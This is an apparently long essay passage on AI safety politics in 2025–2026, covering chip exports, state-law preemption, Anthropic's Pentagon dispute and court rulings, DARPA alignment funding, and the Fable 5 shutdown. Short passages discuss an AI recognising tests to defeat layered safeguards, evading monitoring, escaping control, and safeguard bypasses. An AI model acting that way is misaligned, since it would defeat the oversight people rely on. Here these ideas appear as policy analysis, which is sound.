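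David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended the Gulf deal on his podcast. Mowshowitz responded with *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. He conceded that the deal might serve American interests, depending on terms the public hadn't seen, but considered many of Sacks's arguments nonsense.

In July the administration reversed its own restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said this endangered national security for the sake of "one chipmaker's near-term profits". According to Transformer, the analyst Tao Burga pointed out that Nvidia could not quickly make more H20s, so each one sold to China meant one fewer for American buyers. That month, the Action Plan endorsed export controls and suggested that chips should be able to verify their location. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, cited the passage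 in support of his Chip Security Act. But in December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

Appeals to national security thus worked less well once the policies they supported threatened an American company's sales. Leicht had been more accurate, listing chip controls that hurt American exporters among the policies with no natural fit.

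### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz championed it in the Senate, where a revised version tied federal broadband money to states' compliance. ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the youth-led group Encode campaigned against it. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times*, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

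Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the moratorium, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and abandoned it a day before the vote. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, few senators had any reason to be seen defending it, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators agreed with the AI safety community. Mowshowitz thought the moratorium had come close to passing. Its opponents also included Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups, and several of these had far more influence with Republican senators than any group worried about extinction. The vote was still a rare win for the safety groups against both the industry and the White House, and they achieved it by campaigning openly in a broad coalition.

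Trump kept pushing to preempt state AI laws. At the launch of the Action Plan he called for a single federal standard, and under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. After Congress declined to put preemption into the annual defence bill, he signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states whose laws conflicted with federal policy. The task force could argue, for example, that a law interfered with interstate commerce or violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. State child-safety laws were exempt from the preemption effort.

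Sacks promoted the order. ARI opposed it and expected it to fail in court. The German Marshall Fund noted that many legal experts also expected challenges, since only Congress can preempt state law, but that the threat of a lawsuit might discourage states from passing new laws. The order put at risk laws like California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's governor still signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later that month.

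### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By mid-2025 Sacks was complaining about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". In August he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He pointed out that five American companies were competing closely and none was far ahead, though he allowed that this could change. That is a fair reply to anyone who had expected one AI to overtake all the others within weeks, as Yudkowsky thought possible in 2008, but not to people who worry about competition itself, since a company with four close rivals has less freedom to slow down.

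In October, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI, Sacks accused the company of scaring people to win regulation that would suit it. In a follow-up, he wrote that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" (*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, 2025). Amodei responded by stressing how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, and cited Vance in support. Fortune reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic.

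Safety nonprofits also faced pressure from OpenAI that month. The company had subpoenaed several of them, including Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued.

In November, Sacks made his broadest accusation, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. She had mapped hundreds of organisations working on existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network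 Ethereum. She considered it a top-down movement and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. As proof that the "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, expected AI to do more good than harm.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI could bring enormous benefits but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this concern. The organisation described its grants as thoughtful and nonpartisan. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a popular EA blog, told Fortune that the network was more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks claimed, and that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the extinction risks that the billionaires talk about. He added that wealthy people's belief in a risk was not an argument against it.

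Weiss-Blatt was right that a handful of donors supplied much of the money. But her $1 billion figure covered all efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research, and only a small part of AI safety funding seems to have gone to direct advocacy. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, which was lobbying for the kind of binding rules Sacks feared. The polling is even weaker evidence. Nobody has accused Moskovitz of running a propaganda campaign in the Netherlands, yet the same figures appear in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which shows that the Dutch (36%) and Canadians (40%) are about as pessimistic as Americans.

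Even so, a senior White House adviser had now alleged that the movement's donors, Anthropic and the advocacy groups were all part of one conspiracy. Other Trump officials attacked EA by name the following year.

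## Whether to work with the Pentagon: the Anthropic dispute and military research money in 2026

Jack Clark argued in 2019 that AI researchers should talk to armed forces instead of treating them as adversaries. Anthropic, which he later co-founded, was by its own account the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Seven months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security because it would not drop two conditions on how the military could use its model, Claude. Members of both communities argued over whether Anthropic was right to refuse, and whether it should have worked for the military at all. Alignment researchers faced a similar question on a smaller scale when the Pentagon's research agency offered to fund their work.

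### Anthropic's two conditions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers got. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat these restrictions as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

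In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

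Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

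Amodei (2026) publicly refused a day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). He defended the surveillance condition by arguing that obeying the law was too weak a protection. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. On the weapons condition, he said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

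On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation in a post that a member copied to the EA Forum thread *Department of War*. He accused the company of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

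### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that this did not describe a company openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

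Lin relied heavily on officials' behavior. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". She thought neither was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into the military's copies of Claude. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

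The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. This statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

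Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority's reading would let a defence secretary label as a security threat any contractor who refused his demands.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its conditions. Lin found that the conditions were purely contractual, and that the company could neither impose them technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. Katsas pointed to restrictions in Claude itself that had blocked requests from government users. In California the government's lawyers repeatedly cited one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. Katsas's broader worry is harder to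 dismiss, because a company that can train refusals into one model could train them into another. But every AI supplier could do the same, and the government conceded in California that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other company's model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings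 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision had appeared by early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems and contract work.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He reasoned that software whose terms forbid weapons development is a risk to the Pentagon's suppliers because they build weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two conditions Anthropic had kept were narrower than a ban on weapons development. The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

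### Pride and doubts about the refusal

Many effective altruists were delighted. "I've never been more proud to be part of the Effective Altruism movement," one wrote under Hegseth's post, and another said his sneer at EA had made their heart leap. A commenter, Aithir, called this virtue signalling, arguing that the AI company closest to EA had just suffered a major loss and that members were making enemies of half of American politics over an issue that need not be partisan. Aithir did not think the designation was justified, but preferred a world in which the United States had autonomous weapons to one in which only undemocratic countries did. Another commenter answered that Anthropic had already tried to get on with the administration, and had even denied objecting to the use of its models in the Venezuela operation. Further courtesy would probably not have satisfied Hegseth unless Anthropic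 also dropped its conditions.

Members who read Amodei's statement closely found less in it to be proud of. Jacobine (2026) posted it on the EA Forum, where a user called quinn pointed out that only the surveillance condition was moral. The weapons condition was about timing, and quinn expected Anthropic to drop it once the technology was reliable. A reader outside the United States asked whether the company was fine with mass surveillance of everyone else. Another participant, who also opposed surveillance of any population, complained that Anthropic's critics seldom addressed the hard trade-offs it faced.

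Jacobine argued that autonomous weapons should be permanently off limits. In Jacobine's view, human reflexes are already so good that such weapons would give law-abiding democracies no real advantage in battle. But they would let a dictator do without soldiers, who can refuse to shoot their own people. Amodei evidently disagreed about the military advantage, since he thought the weapons might become vital for defence. Even if he was right, Jacobine's point about dictators would still hold.

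Others objected to Anthropic's working with the military at all. One LessWrong commenter thought that helping to kill people might be worse than the surveillance Anthropic had refused. The commenter argued that nobody understands the causes of misalignment well enough to be sure that an AI trained to help kill some humans won't become interested in killing humans more generally. In another LessWrong thread, someone said that Anthropic's real mistake was making a deal with the military in the first place. Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist, saw little difference between Anthropic and its rivals because Anthropic was still willing to let the military use its AI to recommend targets.

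### Who should have the last word

The designation worried people who had no strong view about the two conditions. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the Pentagon was entitled to reject contract clauses that restricted it, but that it had already agreed to these. He said it could have switched to another supplier but instead threatened to destroy the company unless the terms changed. Dean Ball, who had drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. So did the Institute for Progress, a think tank, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed separate briefs supporting Anthropic.

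Tom Smith drew a bleaker lesson on LessWrong. Employees of AI companies often assume they need not fear misuse if they trust their bosses, but Smith now expected the government to take and adapt whatever AI anyone in the country built. The outcome so far has been less extreme. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic's flotation suggests that the designation did little lasting harm to the company's value. A small company that depended on defence contracts would probably have found it much harder to refuse.

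Some of Smith's readers were more sympathetic to the government. One recalled that LessWrong had generally seen democratic governments as a less imperfect way to govern AI than private companies, and doubted that any big maker of essential military goods had ever refused to work with its own country's forces. The reader also blamed advocates for letting AI safety become partisan, saying that conservatives now saw a company that seemed to dislike them claiming a right to overrule elected leaders on matters of life and death.

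Another participant thought early state control might prevent a chief executive from using an obedient AI to seize power. Someone else replied with the same argument, but replaced the chief executive with the president and the defence secretary. Which danger is greater depends on how well courts and elections still restrain officials, and the two disagreed about that too. The first expected power to keep alternating between the parties, while the second was unsure that the 2028 elections would be free and fair.

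OpenAI tried to satisfy both sides. It announced its own Pentagon deal shortly after the designation. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that AI could expand oversight as well as surveillance, and that Americans didn't need to give up their privacy to be safe. In July OpenAI published principles saying that its Pentagon contracts don't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But it said companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

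As written, these limits resemble the ones for which Hegseth had punished Anthropic. Critics on LessWrong thought the original OpenAI deal mostly restated existing law, which Amodei had considered inadequate. If they were right, the Pentagon had conceded little; otherwise, its main objection to Anthropic was probably about who would interpret the limits.

### Taking the Pentagon's research money

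While the lawsuits were beginning, alignment researchers had a smaller decision to make about whether to take Pentagon money. AE Studio, the company that had pitched AI risk to Republicans in 2024, invited them to apply by 27 March for AICRAFT, a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AE Studio would choose six people with risky, untested ideas and lend each an engineering team for two weeks. The researchers would work about four hours in total, for $1,000, and the best project might get another three months.

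AE Studio argued that armed forces have an unusually strong reason to want alignment solved, because they can't deploy a system that hides its goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. It hoped a successful pilot would lead to far more government funding than charities could provide. AE Studio had a financial interest in this argument because it was being paid to run the programme.

Rorvig objected to the invitation being posted on a safety forum at all. He compared it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for greener drilling. In his view, militaries are the worst possible actors for AI misuse, and the only point of aligning AI for them is to let them build more dangerous systems. He wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, which an AI that merely obeys an army would lack. American operations in Iran and Venezuela made the timing worse.

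Defenders first replied that AICRAFT fell under what the Pentagon classes as basic research, the same category as ordinary science grants, and that DARPA funds weapons-related applications separately. Their main argument was that the Pentagon would build AI whether or not alignment researchers helped, so a boycott would leave it with fewer good researchers and less safe systems. They accused Rorvig of caring more about avoiding complicity than about results, and dismissed moral principles for AI as a wish that nobody knew how to implement technically.

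### Would refusing make any difference?

The defenders were right that the Pentagon would carry on. After Anthropic refused its terms, OpenAI and Google both signed deals. Google's history shows that a refusal can stop a project but may not last. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the work. But in February 2025 it removed its pledge to avoid weapons and surveillance technology, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A 2026 employee letter asking Google to reject all classified work failed. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several people said they had resigned over the April deal. One former DeepMind researcher had first sent executives a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and oversight mechanisms, but Google signed without those protections.

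Whether one researcher's refusal makes military AI less safe depends on who takes the place instead, and there is no general shortage of applicants for alignment money. When the UK AI Security Institute and its partners offered civilian grants for alignment research, they received more than 800 applications and funded 60 in the first round. AICRAFT had six places. If the next person in line is nearly as good, one researcher's decision makes very little difference to the Pentagon's abilities. The comparison is rough, because some of those 800 applicants might also refuse military money or be weaker than the people AICRAFT wanted. A boycott by most of the field, which is closer to what Rorvig was asking for, would have a larger effect on both the safety of military AI and the Pentagon's abilities.

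The idea that defence money pays for work that would otherwise go undone has better support. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint effort with the National Science Foundation to bring universities and companies into AI research for national security. It said that important problems in this area got little attention because they had no immediate commercial use, and DARPA (2026) also called the research underfunded. But alignment researchers have other sources of money. The British fund and its partners had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If someone can do the same project with a civilian grant and publish it, the Pentagon can use the results anyway. One reader of the AICRAFT invitation asked who would own the work and what hurdles researchers would face before publishing. These terms matter because results that stay inside the Pentagon would make its systems safer without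 helping anyone else.

The defenders also treat more reliable military AI as plainly good. Amodei's only stated objections to fully autonomous weapons were that the technology was unreliable and lacked proper guardrails. Successful alignment research would weaken the first objection and might help with the second, bringing these weapons, which many researchers oppose, closer to use. Greater reliability should reduce accidental deaths, but Rorvig was worried about deliberate killing by governments.

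His argument about legitimacy was also stronger than his argument about skill. Six short projects could do little to strengthen the American military, but AE Studio itself presented them as a way to start a much larger relationship between the Pentagon and the field. Mike Vaiana's posts on LessWrong show that AE Studio later announced a second government-funded programme for another six researchers. The first programme had accepted any promising idea about alignment, while the second was for work on one of six questions that AE Studio had chosen.

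### Where members drew the line

Anthropic already helped the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and wanted to continue. So most of the people who praised it probably accepted a good deal of military work and cared most about particular uses. A smaller group opposed working with the military at all. The threads can't show how large either group is.

Members agreed more about the punishment of Anthropic. Even Aithir, who wanted better relations with Trump's movement, thought the designation went too far. But members who agreed that the Pentagon should simply have found another supplier still disagreed about who should set limits for all suppliers. Amodei and OpenAI both wanted Congress to do it. A law against mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it hired, and no executive would have to defy a defence secretary to enforce it.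 Aithir doubted that this would work for long, because any law would soon be out of date if AI kept improving exponentially.

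## How the government's turn to AI oversight revived the insider and outsider debate, spring and summer 2026

In April 2026, while it was suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company thought Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, so it gave the model first to 12 American technology and financial firms, to let them repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more software companies. Within weeks the administration, which had scrapped Biden's safety policies, was considering similar ones. People in the AI safety community, who had argued for years about how to persuade officials, began to argue about what had changed the administration's position.

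### Testing comes back

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the first officials to warn about Mythos, since hackers with such a model could threaten the financial system. He worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to reopen relations with Anthropic, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

On 5 May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers see the worst a model could do. The next day Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require companies to prove models safe before releasing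 them, "just like an FDA drug".

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called this "a 180" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The change was only partial, because CAISI had never stopped testing and the May agreements built on older ones. Officials also talked mainly about hacking and other immediate security risks and much less about existential danger. A background in the community did not guarantee acceptance in government. Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic's technical staff, lost the top job at CAISI after a few days. Unnamed officials said nobody had told them of his appointment, so it is unclear how much his former employer mattered.

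Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

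### The Fable shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this two days later on a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Bessent. The Decoder reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials, and that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called a high-level White House meeting.

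On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, called Dario Amodei and told him to fix the problem fast. Lutnick's letter, which reached Anthropic just after 5 p.m., required a government licence before any foreigner anywhere could use Fable 5 or the full model, Mythos 5. American export rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company also had no good way to check its customers' nationality. Amodei called back when he realised he would have to take both models offline for everyone, and Lutnick told him that was the goal, Axios reported. Both models were offline by 10 p.m. No American administration had explicitly restricted the release of a leading AI model before.

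Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. He relied on powers from a 2018 export law that the department had apparently never used. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quoted specialists who doubted that the rules cover software people use remotely. It also reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

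Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, known flaws that rival models could also find. One official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known someone could get around the safeguards and had released the model anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect.

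Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Cairncross joined a working meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's initial changes inadequate, and the company made more. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

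Lutnick, who a year earlier had complained that people used national security as a pretext for regulation, demanded a licence for an AI model ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. A few officials had improvised the decision after some phone calls. Many safety advocates had long wanted government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic repeated in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it wanted this too, but through a process that Congress had written into law and that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

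In press accounts, the main actors were Amazon, cabinet members and the security agencies, and no safety nonprofit was among them. The community's less visible work may still have helped, since its members had defended CAISI against cuts in 2025. Without CAISI, the Commerce Department would have had fewer people able to judge Anthropic's repairs.

### The bazooka and the useful assistant

*The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026), posted on LessWrong and then on the EA Forum on 1 July, argues that the community pays too little attention to work it cannot see. Charbel-Raphael, a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, listed 14 questions, most of them about who had secured some result in Europe or at international bodies. The last was "Who briefed the American administration after Mythos?" He did not know many of the answers, and he suspected that most readers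 had not heard of Lutnick or Cairncross before Fable. He estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, mostly private memos and letters to individual policymakers.

The essay compares two ways of dealing with officials, which it calls "bazooka" and "useful assistant". Someone in bazooka mode delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs that week, as if there will be no other chance. Charbel-Raphael used to work this way, and says many technically trained newcomers do because they think there is little time left. The useful assistant listens first, finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it, and introduces someone who can help, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophe. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the assistant's real concern, and by then trusts the answer. Charbel-Raphael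 adds that the assistant must at some point explain the risks plainly, or may become a sycophant.

He gives the example of a UNESCO working group that was drafting a report on red lines for AI. The draft addressed how people should not use AI, but not how AI systems themselves should not behave, so it barely covered loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the group added.

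Which style works depends partly on how many people make the decisions. A parliament has hundreds of members, so a campaigner who alienates one can try another. In the executive branch, perhaps three or four people decide AI policy, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can end a campaigner's access to all of them. France is an extreme case because its president is powerful and most of its AI legislation comes from the European Union. Charbel-Raphael would rather spend his time on two or three French officials than on the whole parliament, though with triple the staff he would assign a third of it to legislators. He also points out that executives enforce whatever legislators pass, and that the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses or models that companies use only internally.

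He acknowledges that the main weakness of this kind of access is that it depends on who holds office this year and "most likely evaporates on election day", whereas laws and public opinion change more slowly and can survive a hostile government.

Charbel-Raphael says he has no experience in the United States, but he suspects that one receptive legislator can matter a great deal there, and gives the example of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53. The Fable affair fits his theory better than this caution suggests, since a handful of officials took the models away from everyone in a day. But in the weeks before it, whoever had helped prepare the broader May order lost ground when Sacks and the technology executives called the president. An adviser whom a few officials trust can lose to people the president trusts more, and Trump's circle included many such people.

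### What the outsiders answered

In February, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers directly about the risk of human extinction from AI, argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) that most policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the danger that it might kill everyone. In his view, most AI policy organisations worry so much about looking respectable because they act as though officials know the argument and have yet to be persuaded. If ignorance is the obstacle, the remedy is to tell as many people as possible. Charbel-Raphael agreed that policymakers were unaware of the danger. A LessWrong critic doubted the remedy, saying that briefing over 150 British representatives would prove little unless many of them made AI takeover a core issue.

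Alfour also objected to how CeSIA measures success, an objection Charbel-Raphael reports and takes seriously. One of CeSIA's main measures is how often official documents cite its recommendations. But officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a rising count may only mean that CeSIA has learned to write what they like. The UNESCO section partly answers this objection, because it added a subject the drafters had left out. Trump's June order fits his objection better. It sorts models by their ability to hack, which Mythos had just made impossible to ignore, and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. Charbel-Raphael noticed the same gap among the policymakers he follows. He thought Mythos and the Pentagon dispute had done more to alert people to AI's dangers than any open letter, but that the lesson people had drawn so far was about cyberattacks.

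He also complained that outsiders who demand a moratorium sometimes neglect modest measures that could pass, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. He cut a line from an early draft that said the public has no power, because he had decided that public concern determines what officials are allowed to spend time on. He thinks child safety dominates AI policy in several countries because of public concern rather than the influence of experts.

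A reader who works in the same French circles made a sharper criticism in the discussion under *The invisible side of AI governance*. The reader argued that nobody can criticise work they cannot see, so bad work goes uncorrected. If only three or four officials matter, a clumsy group could spoil relations for everyone else, and the others might never find out why. The reader also feared that a trusted adviser learns to avoid raising anything unwelcome, and so ends up slowing things down. The reader wanted advisers to keep talking to officials, but to say openly what they believe and why. Charbel-Raphael had already edited the essay to make clear that CeSIA was absent from most of the rooms on his list.

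This problem is hard for insiders to fix, because they would soon lose their access if they published as much about their work as outside groups can. PauseAI's lobbyists and the Center for AI Policy could at least publish how many meetings they held and which bills they wanted, and readers then argued about whether the work had been worth the money.

### Do partial safeguards add up?

Charbel-Raphael suspects that some of the quarrel over tactics comes from a technical disagreement. Insiders tend to believe in defence in depth, which people in the field compare to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes but the stack lets little through. The safeguards include tests before release, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and legal liability, and people who think this way see getting one more into an official document as real progress.

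Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all three together will miss only one in a thousand. But an AI that can plan far ahead and recognise when people are testing it might beat all three with the same skills. In the worst case, the three together would still miss one in ten. Outsiders mostly expect something closer to the worst case, so they see little point in adding safeguards and want to stop companies from building such systems.

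Charbel-Raphael admits that the argument for layers only works if the layers fail for different reasons. He thinks this is likely for laws and institutions, since an audit might fail because the auditor is incompetent, while a liability rule might fail because a court reads it narrowly. He is less confident about technical methods. People he respects think that reading a model's written reasoning and inspecting its internal activity would often fail together. His best defence of partial measures is that some produce evidence. If monitoring caught an AI deceiving its developers, politicians might then support the stronger measures that outsiders want now. Monitoring would not produce that evidence if the AI were good enough to avoid being caught, which is the case outsiders worry about most.

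Anthropic had also used the layered argument to defend Fable. It said that probably no company could yet prevent every bypass, so it tried to make bypasses narrow or expensive and monitored users to catch those that remained. According to press reports, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. They eventually accepted improved safeguards along with promises to monitor and report, which is also defence in depth. This may be a sensible way to deal with human hackers, who vary in skill and leave traces, but that is little evidence that it would work against an AI trying to escape control.

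### The case for a broader movement

Both the insiders and the blunt campaigners were mostly AI safety people talking to politicians. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that neither group would get far without the support of many ordinary people. It described the "Stop the AI Race" protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, where Nate Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. The article argued that only a limited number of people would rally behind demands such as asking chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did.

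Many Americans dislike AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed the immigration agency ICE. But in a 2025 survey by Seismic, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer proposed campaigning on jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and presenting loss of control as an extreme case of the same problem, which is that a few companies have too much power. Alex McCoy, who organises progressives for the advocacy group Humans First, said people who care about such issues may well believe in Skynet too. He expected Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and to listen to whichever organised groups turned up.

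Anton Leicht, who had warned advocates in 2025 against flattering Republicans, rejected the idea. He thought a movement that took on everyone's complaints would eventually drop the extinction risk it was meant to address. Demands for child-safety laws and bans on data centres can draw protesters without making a rogue AI any less likely. He thought the field's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and feared a badly run movement could damage both.

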